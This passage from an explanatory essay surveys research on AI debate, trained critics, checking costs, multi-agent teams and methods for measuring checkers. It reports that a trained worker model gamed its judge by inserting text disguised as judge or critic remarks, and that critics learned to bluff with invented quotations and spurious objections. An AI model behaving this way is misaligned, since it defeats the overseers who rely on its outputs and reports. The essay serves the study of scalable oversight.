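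Irving and his colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to express the idea. A judge who can make only quick checks can settle the problems in the class NP when given one written proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

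The result assumes that the honest debater can find the faulty step and that the judge decides the last step correctly. In practice, an argument may contain an error that neither debater can locate. Theorists have since designed versions of debate to reduce this risk, but experiments have mostly tested simpler forms.

### Does hearing a critic help the judge?

In 2022, short debates between people failed to make judges more accurate on reading-comprehension questions. Later studies gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate did better than consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to debate such hidden texts. A member of that team reported in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that debate was the only format they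 tested in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

A debater who quotes from a text the judge cannot see gives the judge new evidence, whereas a code reviewer can usually see all of the code. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied the second situation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model answered a programming or logic problem, and a critic running the same model said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge, which saw everything, then decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison without a critic, the strong model argued for its own answer.

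The table shows the change in a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising incorrect ones. The last two columns show how often the judge had done its own checking when it reached the right verdict.

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
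| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairs, though the gain in the third fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge treated the critic's comments as claims to check. The judge's miss rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and its false alarm rate hardly changed. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. There were only five pairs, and the two conditions always occurred together, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough by itself.

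Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with the answer, so it was closer to an ordinary checker than an opponent. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's. An operator who trusted the critic could therefore have used its verdict directly. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first comment, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

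Judging is harder when the opposing sides are fixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate a little-known technology, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. Human judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, who argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be chance.

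Guessing would have given 50%, so the debates moved people from somewhat worse than chance to somewhat better. They corrected some false beliefs but were hardly a reliable check. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related statement that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they describe as a transfer of the benefit, but the difference could easily be random variation.

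Groups of human judges did better. When their votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate in one setting raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. No way of combining AI judges significantly improved a group's accuracy. In groups of identical models, minorities that started with the right answer gave it up more often than minorities that started with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern was reversed in mixed groups.

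*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports better results for AI judges. After debates about COVID-19 claims, models given human personas reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for people. Debate improved people's accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. Debate thus helped human judges in both studies, but it is hard to predict when it will help an AI judge.

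### Training a worker against its critic

Adversarial roles may matter more during training, when a worker has thousands of chances to learn what a judge will wrongly accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a worker model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. It gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the worker's reward was the fraction of favourable verdicts.

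Without a critic, the worker learned to deceive the judge, and the reward kept rising as accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of the worker's solutions contained text made to look like remarks from the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Kenton and colleagues then added a critic with the same weights as the worker. The judge read the critique before deciding, and the critic's reward was the share of verdicts that went against the worker. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the worker, the worker received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The self-grading model described earlier also played both worker and checker, but both of its roles gained from a "yes", whereas the worker and critic here have opposing rewards.

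With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy didn't fall after its peak. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points). The stability matters more in practice because, on tasks without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training.

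This success depended on keeping critiques short. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors fully. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such restrictions, debate training will usually produce a critic that exploits the judge. They cite a similar experiment in which the worker became more accurate even as the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

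They also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic then learned to bluff by inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the worker had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the worker reply nearly restored the accuracy reached with the normal judge. A reply may therefore help against a critic that has learned to bluff, even though it added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, where nobody had trained the critics to win.

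In a further test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for recognising whether solutions were correct, and it learned to do so fairly well. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The bottleneck was persuading the judge, since the critic could often identify which solutions were wrong.

All of these results concern mathematics problems with a single correct answer. A judge assessing a research plan may find it much harder to tell a sound objection from one that is merely plausible.

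### Must the opponent keep adapting?

Kirchner and colleagues trained a new verifier after every round of attacks, and Kenton and colleagues trained the critic alongside the worker. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that critics that did not change did no better than having no critic, and concluded that training the critic and worker together is essential. This fits the earlier finding that a checker trained only on old programs never sees the writer's new mistakes.

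The research group Arcadia Alignment reached a different result in 2026 with a method that uses less compute and changes no weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. To imitate training the worker more strongly, the researchers took the solution that the judge rated highest from a larger sample. To imitate training the critic more strongly, they took the most damaging critique from a larger sample.

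On programming problems, selecting solutions only for the judge's approval made them less accurate. Adding an ordinary critique removed this effect. Selecting the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a random one made no significant difference on these problems or on the study's logic puzzles and formal proofs. An unchanging critic provided almost all of the benefit.

The two findings may be compatible. Selection can only pick from what a model already writes, so the worker never learns a trick that works on every problem, such as posing as the judge. An unchanging critic may be enough until the worker has found such a trick. Arcadia Alignment's main comparison also covered only 28 problems, and its estimates became noisier as the selection of critiques became stricter, so it could have missed a small benefit. Kenton and colleagues give few details of their runs with unchanging critics.

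### Critics that invent flaws

Kenton and colleagues first told the critic to be an "honest broker" who confirms correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it rarely conceded, because conceding earned it almost nothing, while objecting to a sound solution sometimes won a few votes.

One remedy is a penalty for objections that the judge rejects, but how well this works depends on the judge. Suppose the critic earns 1 for an accepted objection and loses k for a rejected one, and saying nothing earns 0. Let the judge accept true objections with probability t and false ones with probability f. An objection with acceptance probability a earns a − k(1 − a) on average, which is positive if k is below a / (1 − a). For a critic that knows which flaws are real, reporting only those is the best strategy if

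f / (1 − f) < k < t / (1 − t).

If the judge accepts 90% of true objections and 10% of false ones, any penalty between 0.11 and 9 works. If it accepts 60% of true objections and 50% of false ones, the penalty must be between 1 and 1.5. With a smaller penalty, the critic objects to everything, and with a larger one it never objects. If the judge can't tell true objections from false ones, no penalty works.

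CriticGPT, OpenAI's first trained critic for code, showed the same tension between missing real flaws and reporting false ones (McAleese et al., *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described them, and the critic learned from people's ratings of its critiques. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred the critic's comments to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases. However, the critic also reported bugs that did not exist, and a setting that favoured longer critiques increased both the real and the false bugs it reported. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

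That model was from the GPT-4 generation. OpenAI's later code reviewer, described at the start, trades more missed errors for fewer false alarms.

Another approach is to build the penalty into the critic's training. *MADA-RL* (2026) describes a method for small models in which several generators answer a question and a critic sees their answers before giving its own. The main part of the critic's training signal is 2 × (critic's correctness − average correctness of the generators), where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

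| | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All generators right | 0 | −2 |
| Half of them right | +1 | −1 |
| No generator right | +2 | 0 |

The critic receives the largest reward for being right when every generator is wrong, and the largest penalty for overturning an answer they all got right. It is therefore penalised when an invented flaw leads it away from a correct answer, unlike in Kenton and colleagues' game. This requires someone to know the correct answers during training, but the training signal then no longer depends on whether the critic convinced a judge.

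### Assigned and sincere dissent

Organisations used adversarial roles long before language models existed. In devil's advocacy, one member of a group is assigned to criticise a proposal, whatever that member thinks of it. In a 1990 meta-analysis of experiments, Charles Schwenk found that decisions were better with a devil's advocate than when a group simply received an expert's recommendation. The evidence was less clear for dialectical inquiry, in which someone develops an opposing plan from opposite assumptions.

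Assigned criticism may therefore be better than none, but sincere disagreement seems to be better still. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups containing a member who really held a minority view with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led people to produce more and better solutions than any version of the devil's advocate tested. The experiment measured the solutions people produced, not the share of planted flaws they found, so it is only indirect evidence about error checking.

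The persuasion motive described earlier could explain part of this, since a devil's advocate need not believe in his own side. Listeners may also learn more from a sincere objection. Suppose 30% of proposals are faulty, and a sincere colleague objects to 80% of the faulty ones and 20% of the sound ones. When she objects, the probability that the proposal is faulty rises from 30% to 63% (0.24 / 0.38). A devil's advocate objects every time, so his objecting leaves the probability at 30%. His objection helps only if the group examines his reasons and can tell whether they are sound.

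## What does checking cost, and how much of it is worth buying?

Examining an objection takes time that the group could spend on other work. Checking also delays the work being checked, and the worker and the checker have to exchange enough information for the checker to judge it. Every false alarm makes somebody investigate or redo something that was sound. Whether checking is worthwhile depends mainly on how much damage a missed error does and how many errors the checker catches.

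### A break-even model

Suppose a system has 100 components, and each can either make one unit of output a week or check ten. Five percent of the units are faulty. A fault that a checker finds can be repaired without losing any output, but each fault that escapes loses the system L units of output.

Suppose each escaped fault reduces net output by L units. If all 100 components produce, 5 faults escape and the net output is 100 − 5L. Reviewing everything takes about 9 components, which leaves 91 to produce. If the checkers catch 80% of the faults, about 0.9 escape and the net output is 90.9 − 0.9L. Checking therefore increases net output only when L is above 2.2. If blind spots shared with the workers cut the checkers' catch rate to 30%, L must be above 5.

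In general, if e is the share of faulty units, c is the catch rate and each checker can review r units, checking pays when

L > 1 / (e × (1 + c × r)).

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Checking pays if an escaped fault costs more than |
|---|---|
| Original example | 2.2 units |
| Checkers catch 30% of faults instead of 80% | 5.0 units |
| Checkers also reject 5% of sound units, which are then lost | 3.3 units |
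| Waiting for review reduces the value of every unit by 5% | 3.3 units |
| Only 1% of units are faulty | 11 units |
| Checking a unit takes as long as making it | 11 units |

In this model, each extra checker brings the same gain as the last until every unit has had one review, so the operator should check either everything or nothing. That changes if the operator can tell which units are risky. Suppose a tenth of them have a 32% chance of being faulty and the rest have a 2% chance, which still averages 5%. Checking the risky tenth takes only one component and raises net output once each escaped fault reduces it by about 0.4 units. Checking the rest as well is worthwhile only above about 5.4 units. If each escaped fault reduces net output by 3 units, net output is 85 with no checking, 88 with full checking and 92 with checks on only the risky tenth.

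A second review of every unit is harder to justify because few faults are left to find. If the second checker catches 80% of what the first missed, the second review is worthwhile once an escaped fault costs about 10 units. If it catches only 30%, an escaped fault must cost about 23 units. The 30% rate is realistic, since GPT-5.4 found 31% of the errors Claude had missed in Song's experiment.

### Should both checkers have to approve?

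The value of a second checker also depends on how the system combines the two verdicts. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of doing this in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In a hierarchy, a proposal goes ahead only if both screeners approve it. In a polyarchy, either screener can approve it alone, just as an inventor turned down by one investor can try another.

Suppose each screener passes 90% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent.

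| Rule | Good proposals passed | Bad proposals passed |
|---|---|---|
| One screener | 90% | 20% |
| Both must approve | 81% (0.9²) | 4% (0.2²) |
| Either may approve | 99% (1 − 0.1²) | 36% (1 − 0.8²) |

Compared with a single screener, requiring both approvals loses 9% of the good proposals and stops a further 16% of the bad ones. Letting either screener approve accepts a further 9% of the good proposals and a further 16% of the bad ones. If half of all proposals are good, requiring both is better when a bad proposal loses more than 0.56 times what a good one earns (9/16). If 95% are good, as in the break-even example, that threshold rises to 10.7 times, because the second screener has far more good proposals to reject by mistake.

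One of the two-screener rules is always at least as good as a single screener if screening is free, but the second screener may not be worth it if each review has a cost. Suppose half of the proposals are good, a good one earns 1 and a bad one loses 1. For every 100 proposals, a single screener accepts 45 good ones and 10 bad ones, which earns 35. A hierarchy accepts 40.5 good ones and 2 bad ones on average, which earns 38.5. The second screener reviews the 55 proposals that the first one passed, so adding it pays only if a review costs less than about 0.064 (3.5 / 55). If the two screeners always agreed, the second would add to the cost without changing any decisions.

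### What agent teams spend on coordination

These models leave out the effort of passing work from one component to another. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, illustrates this effort with a bug fix in three steps: interpreting a failed test, finding the cause and writing the patch. If each step takes 100 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), one agent needs 300. Three specialists, one for each step, hand the work over twice. If each handover takes 25 tokens to write and the recipient uses another 20 to reconstruct missing context, the total rises to 390. To match the single agent's successes per token, the team would have to succeed 1.3 times as often, for example 91% of the time instead of 70%.

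Banu also gives an example in which the extra cost could be worthwhile. Three agents each write part of a software change, each makes an error with probability 0.1, and any error makes the whole change fail. The change therefore fails 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). A reviewer who catches half the errors reduces this to 14%. These numbers are illustrative, and Banu assumes the errors are independent.

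Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides up the task and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate each other. A hybrid team has both an orchestrator and messages between the other agents. The April 2026 version covers 260 combinations of team, model and task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. All the teams had the same tools and instructions.

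The table gives their averages. A turn is one round of reasoning and response, and overhead is the percentage of extra turns compared with a single agent. The last column is each team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, calculated from the success rates.

| Team | Turns per task | Overhead | Success rate | Published "error amplification" | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
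| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

An overhead of 285% may not mean that a system used almost four times as many tokens, because Kim, Gu and colleagues say they gave every system the same token budget, averaging 4,800 per task. If so, a single agent had about 670 tokens for each turn, a centralised team about 170 and a hybrid team about 110, so coordination left the teams with shorter reasoning in each turn. However, the paper also reports that centralised teams had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens as single agents. That is hard to reconcile with equal budgets and nearly equal success rates, so it is unclear how many tokens the teams actually used.

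The error figures need even more care. Earlier versions of the paper, which covered 180 combinations and four sets of tasks, reported that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. Banu repeats these figures and uses the older definition of amplification, the team's error rate divided by the single agent's. But the figures can't be ratios of failed tasks, because the single agent fails 53.4% of the time, so even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.87.

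The April 2026 version now describes 17.2 and 4.4 as "trace-level" amplification, an estimate from the agents' logs of how much extra work coordination failures cause, so 17.2 does not mean seventeen times as many wrong answers. The paper calls the ratio of failed tasks "task-level" amplification and puts it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Of the averages in the table, only the independent team's falls in that range. These averages seem to have been carried over from the earlier version, since they did not change when the researchers added two sets of tasks. The trace-level measure is also puzzling, because independent teams score highest on it even though the paper records no coordination failures for them.

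Results also differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On financial analysis, centralised teams succeeded 63.1% of the time and single agents 34.9%, a relative improvement of 81%. Much of this gain probably came from splitting up the research, because independent teams, which did no cross-checking, also improved on single agents by 57%. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, centralised teams succeeded only 28.2% of the time, compared with 56.8% for single agents. A single agent could craft a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

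Cross-checking caught mistakes. Teams with an orchestrator or debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents on average, while independent teams made 4.6% more. But the extra structure also caused coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who should do what, at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

Kim, Gu and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This fits the break-even model, in which checking is worth less when there are fewer errors to catch. The threshold matched the results for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set in the two task sets added later. But the statistical support is weaker than the paper claims. The evidence that extra agents are less useful when a single agent is strong was only suggestive. The effect that remained significant after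 corrections was that teams do better on tasks that single agents also do well. Teams also sometimes helped above the threshold. On a set of office tasks, decentralised teams succeeded 66.4% of the time, compared with 62.9% for a single agent.

Larger teams need disproportionately more turns. A curve fitted to the averages predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, and the researchers warn that reasoning becomes too thin beyond three or four agents. Yet in a separate test with up to nine agents, teams running Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. In centralised teams that mixed strong and weak models, giving the stronger model to the agents doing the work helped more than giving it to the orchestrator. An operator who can afford only one strong model may therefore do better to use it for production than for supervision, although an orchestrator plans the work as well as checking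 it.

### More answers or more checks?

A similar choice arises with a single model, which can use its computation either to write more answers to a question or to check the ones it has. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods that use the same amount of computation. In the first, the model writes many solutions and the method picks the most common answer. In the second, the model writes fewer solutions and checks each one several times, and the method picks the solution with the highest average score.

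They count the cost of S solutions with V checks each as

S × (1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. In their main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved competition mathematics problems, and a version of the same model with extra training did the checking. A check could be twice as long as a solution, so λ was 2. One solution with 32 checks then costs as much as 65 solutions. A budget that would pay for 256 solutions and a vote pays for only about four solutions with 32 checks each.

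Earlier comparisons had ignored the computation used for checking. For the same number of solutions, checking was more accurate than voting, and it matched voting's accuracy with a quarter as many solutions. When Singhi and colleagues included the checks, checking needed eight times as much computation as voting to reach the same accuracy. Checking eventually overtook voting because voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, but a gain of 3.8% over the best voting result took 128 times as much computation.

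The break-even model gives a similar result. If a check takes twice as much work as the unit it examines, each checker reviews only half a unit, and the threshold rises from 2.2 to about 14 units. Checking an answer can take much less work than producing it, as when a program runs a set of tests. A model that has to reason through every step of a solution loses most of that advantage.

Checking helped most on hard problems, where it improved on voting by up to 30% in relative terms. On such problems, the right answer may appear only once or twice among many wrong ones, and a good checker can still pick it out when a vote would reject it. The quality of the checks also mattered, since a model trained to check needed much less computation than an untrained one to reach the same accuracy.

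An operator with a large budget also has to divide it between solutions and checks, because having too few of either may mean that no correct solution is generated or identified. Singhi and colleagues fitted power laws to the best combinations and found that, as the budget increases, the number of solutions should grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks on each. For a budget 100 times larger, that means roughly 16 to 22 times as many solutions and five or six times as many checks on each.

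Most of these experiments used small, old models, and the main one covered only 128 problems, so the exact ratios may not apply to current systems. They also used mathematics and science questions, where a program can easily count matching answers. A majority vote doesn't work for 256 business plans, because no two would match, so checking may be the only option there even if it takes a lot of computation. The comparison also covers only the computation used to answer a question. Singh and colleagues found that checking during training can also improve the model's own work.

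### Do cheap programs make extra versions worthwhile?

Cost was also a major objection to N-version programming. According to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?*, writing N independent versions of a program costs about N times as much as writing one. This restricted the method mainly to safety-critical systems. Language models have now made programs much cheaper to write. The post mentions one project that used them to produce 34 chess engines in 17 programming languages.

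In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a vote among three programs prevented about 660 failures in a million cases. Over a million runs, the two extra versions would cost about $300 per failure avoided if each cost $100,000 to write, and about 30 cents if each cost $100. At the lower price, extra versions would be worth considering even for ordinary business software.

This calculation assumes that machine-written versions fail together no more often than the students' programs did. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus tested this by giving Knight and Leveson's specification to coding agents from five companies. According to Shape of Code, the agents wrote 23 versions in each of three programming languages. Of these 69, 48 passed the acceptance test and ran on the same million inputs. The table shows the number of inputs on which at least two programs in the same language failed.

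| Language | Expected if failures were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Python | 57 | 424 |
| Rust | 6 | 424 |

The students' programs failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. The Pascal and Rust programs in the new experiment failed together about 70 times as often. The machine-written programs also failed less often individually, so voting among them does not necessarily give worse results overall. But the nearly identical totals suggest that the same few hundred inputs caused failures in all three languages. If so, the cause probably lies in the specification or in a mistake that all the models tend to make.

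When the same inputs are hard for every version, adding more versions stops helping quite soon, even if they cost nothing. In the earlier example with easy and hard inputs, a vote among a thousand programs would be wrong 5.0% of the time, the same as a vote among three, because each program has a 50% chance of failing on a hard input and the majority does no better.

Shape of Code suggests that machine-written code may not need to become as reliable as compiler output, as long as the companies selling the models make sure the models' mistakes are uncorrelated. The experiment shows they have not yet done so, and no company has much control over the mistakes its competitors' models make.

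Even when code is cheap, somebody still has to write the specification and the acceptance test, update every version when the requirements change, and find out why the versions disagree. Running three programs also takes about three times as much computation as running one. An operator can avoid the extra running costs by comparing the versions before release, investigating the disagreements and deploying only one. This helps to find errors, but it won't reveal a mistake that all the versions make. Cheap code therefore weakens the old objection without removing it, and makes careful specification a larger share of the cost of reliability.

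### Why optimising for output removes checkers

The analysis so far assumes that the operator knows how often errors occur and how much loss they cause. An optimiser that adjusts a system to raise its measured output may never observe either.

Suppose that the 100 components in the earlier example produce only serious faults. These occur in one of every 10,000 units, and each fault that goes undetected loses the system 2,000 units. Without checkers, the system makes 100 units a week and loses an average of 20 to faults, for a net output of 80. With full checking and an 80% catch rate, it makes 90.9 units and loses an average of 3.6, for a net output of 87.3, so the checkers are worth keeping.

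But an unchecked system has a serious fault only about once in 100 weeks. In 89% of twelve-week quarters it has none, and its output in those quarters is 10% higher than it would be with checkers. A manager who removed the checkers and looked at the next quarter's figures would usually conclude that the decision was good. The manager would need about 3,600 weeks of data from each arrangement, or nearly 70 years, for the benefit of checking to reach twice its standard error.

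Competition makes this worse. Suppose an owner runs ten such systems side by side, five with checkers and five without, and copies whichever had the highest output last quarter. At least one unchecked system will almost certainly have avoided a serious fault, so the owner will copy a system without checkers, even if the other unchecked systems suffered enormous losses. This can happen without anyone disliking checking or hiding an error.

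Delay has the same effect even if faults are common. If a fault takes two years to come to light, every quarterly comparison before then favours the unchecked system. Similarly, if training computes a reward at the end of each run, harm that appears later cannot affect that reward. Checking can survive such training when it brings a benefit within the run, as internal reviews may have done in Zarov and colleagues' organisations.

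One remedy is to fix a minimum amount of checking that the optimiser cannot change. Another is to subtract the expected loss from the score as each unit is produced, instead of waiting for the loss to occur. In the example, the expected loss is 0.2 units (2,000 / 10,000) for an unreviewed unit and 0.04 for a reviewed one. With these deductions, the system scores 80 a week without checkers and 87.3 with them, so removing the checkers lowers the score immediately. However, the designers have to estimate the fault rate, the loss and the catch rate in advance. If they apply the smaller deduction to every reviewed unit, a checker that approves everything without reading it will get the same deduction as one that catches 80% of the faults.

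## How can one tell whether a checker works?

To credit a checker with preventing faults, an operator needs to know how many it catches, and the easiest figures to collect don't show this. Suppose a worker submits 1,000 outputs, 20 of which contain an error. One checker approves everything without reading it. Another finds 80% of the errors and wrongly rejects 3% of the sound outputs.

| | Approves everything | Reads the work |
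|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Sound outputs rejected | 0 of 980 | 29 of 980 |
| Agreement with the worker | 100% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy of verdicts | 98.0% | 96.7% |

When 98% of the work is sound, a checker that approves everything is 98% accurate, which can be higher than the accuracy of a checker that finds real errors. It also always agrees with the worker, since the worker submits only what it believes to be correct. The number of reported errors is also a poor measure, because it doesn't show how many the checker missed. If a checker reports four errors in 1,000 outputs, there may have been five, of which it found 80%, or 40, of which it found 10%.

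### What a checker adds to the others

The miss rate avoids these problems, but it doesn't show whether a checker is worth adding to a system that already has one. Suppose 10,000 outputs contain 200 errors, and the current reviewer finds 150 of them. Candidate A finds the same 150 and 10 more. Candidate B finds only 100, but 30 of those are among the 50 the current reviewer missed. A has the lower miss rate (20% against 50%), but adding B leaves 20 errors undetected, while adding A leaves 40.

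The figure to compare is the conditional detection rate, which is the share of the errors missed by the other checkers that a checker finds. This rate is 20% for A and 60% for B. In Song's experiment, it was 31% for GPT-5.4 as Claude's second reviewer.

False alarms also matter more for a later checker, because fewer real errors are left to find. Suppose B wrongly reports 1% of sound outputs, or about 100 of them. If B worked alone, about half of its reports would be true (100 of 198). As a second checker, it adds 30 new true reports and about 100 false ones, so less than a quarter of the reports it adds are true.

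Calculating the conditional detection rate requires a list of the errors that the other checkers missed, but that list can't include errors that every checker missed. For example, *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports on nine attempts, by people and language models, to pick out the relevant studies from a large collection. Of 316 studies confirmed as relevant, all nine attempts kept 84. Another seven were each kept by only one attempt, always a human one. However, the researchers could confirm a study only if at least one of the four original screening methods had put it forward, so they couldn't count the relevant studies that all four had missed.

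### Planting errors

One way to test a checker is to add an error to sound work, record it, and give the work to the checker without mentioning the error. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) did this with scientific manuscripts. In one kind of change, the abstract gives a 2.5-fold speed-up while the results still give 2.25. In another, the text describes a model as trained and evaluated on the same data, although another section describes separate sets.

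Planting errors can reveal that a checker misses mistakes even when its reports look careful. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), a language model reviewed a table of facts that a person had copied from ten documents. The researchers gave every document a wrong publication date, and the model caught one of the ten. They also swapped columns and rows, which put wrong entries in 40 cells, and it caught none of them. It cited page numbers as the source of the wrong entries, so a detailed report is weak evidence that a checker has done the work. Newer models may do much better.

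The tester also needs unaltered work, because planted errors measure misses but not false alarms. Measuring the conditional detection rate, the share of the first checker's misses that the second one finds, takes many planted errors. If the first checker finds 90% of them, only 10 out of every 100 are left to test the second. If the second finds five of those ten, its rate is 50% with a standard error of 16 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points takes about 1,000 planted errors.

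In *Aegis*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated the process for teams of agents. They first ran six kinds of team on tasks such as mathematics and programming, with the randomness turned off, and kept the runs that succeeded. They then repeated each run while another language model interfered with one or more of the agents, either by altering what an agent read or by replacing what it wrote. In a programming task, for example, it might add an infinite loop. They kept the repeated runs that failed and labelled each with the type of error planted and the agent it was planted in. This produced 9,533 failed runs with known causes.

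Kong and colleagues built the collection to train models to identify which agent went wrong. It can't be used to measure how often the teams catch errors themselves, because runs in which the team corrected the planted error succeeded and were discarded. If a team's reviewer caught 60 of 100 planted errors, the collection would contain only the other 40, and the reviewer would appear to miss every error. The retained runs are still useful for testing an additional checker. Because the team failed to correct the errors in these runs, the checker's detection rate on them is close to a conditional detection rate.

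### When planted errors are too easy

A checker may find planted errors more easily than natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained small models to recognise and correct errors inserted into multiplication problems and Sudoku puzzles. Some of the models then performed more than 40 percentage points worse on their own errors than on inserted ones.

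How well a checker performs also depends on who made the errors. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that existing automated tests missed bugs far more often in human-written programs than in programs written by language models. The models' bugs were much alike, while people's bugs were of many types. A developer who evaluated these tests only on the models' bugs would therefore overestimate how well they check people's code.

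Even if each planted error is realistic, a test can misstate a checker's detection rate if the mix of error types differs from that in real work. Suppose a checker finds 90% of slips, such as a wrong index, and 30% of omissions, such as a case nobody thought of. If 80% of the planted errors are slips, it finds 78% of the errors in the test (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3). But in real work, earlier tests usually remove most slips before the checker sees them. If only 20% of the remaining errors are slips, the checker finds 42% of them. Testers can correct for this by measuring the detection rate for each type separately and weighting it by how common that type is in the real work the checker sees. They can also plant old mistakes that got through, so that the test isn't limited to errors that are easy to think of.

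### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Another method needs no planted errors. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of a second catch carry a mark. Two checkers can do the same with errors. Suppose they work separately and find a and b errors, with c in common. The first checker found a share c/b of the second one's errors. If it found the same share of all errors, the total is

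N ≈ a / (c/b) = ab/c.

If two checkers each find 40 errors and 16 of these are the same, the capture–recapture method estimates a total of 100. Together they have found 64, so about 36 remain. The method requires knowing who found each error. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) lists the necessary counts as the errors found only by the first inspector, only by the second, and by both. A team loses this information if its reviewers add their findings to a single list without names.

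The formula assumes that an error found by one checker is no more likely than any other error to be found by the second. This fails if some errors are harder than others for both checkers. Suppose there are 100 errors, and each checker independently finds 50 of them with probability 0.7 and the other 50 with probability 0.1. Each then finds 40 on average (35 + 5), and they share 25 (50 × 0.7² + 50 × 0.1²), so the estimated total is 40 × 40 / 25 = 64. The checkers have found 55 different errors between them, so 45 remain, but the estimate implies that only 9 do.

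The cause is the variance in difficulty from Eckhardt and Lee's model. If m is the average probability that a checker finds an error and v is the variance of that probability across errors, the estimate comes out at roughly

N × m² / (m² + v).

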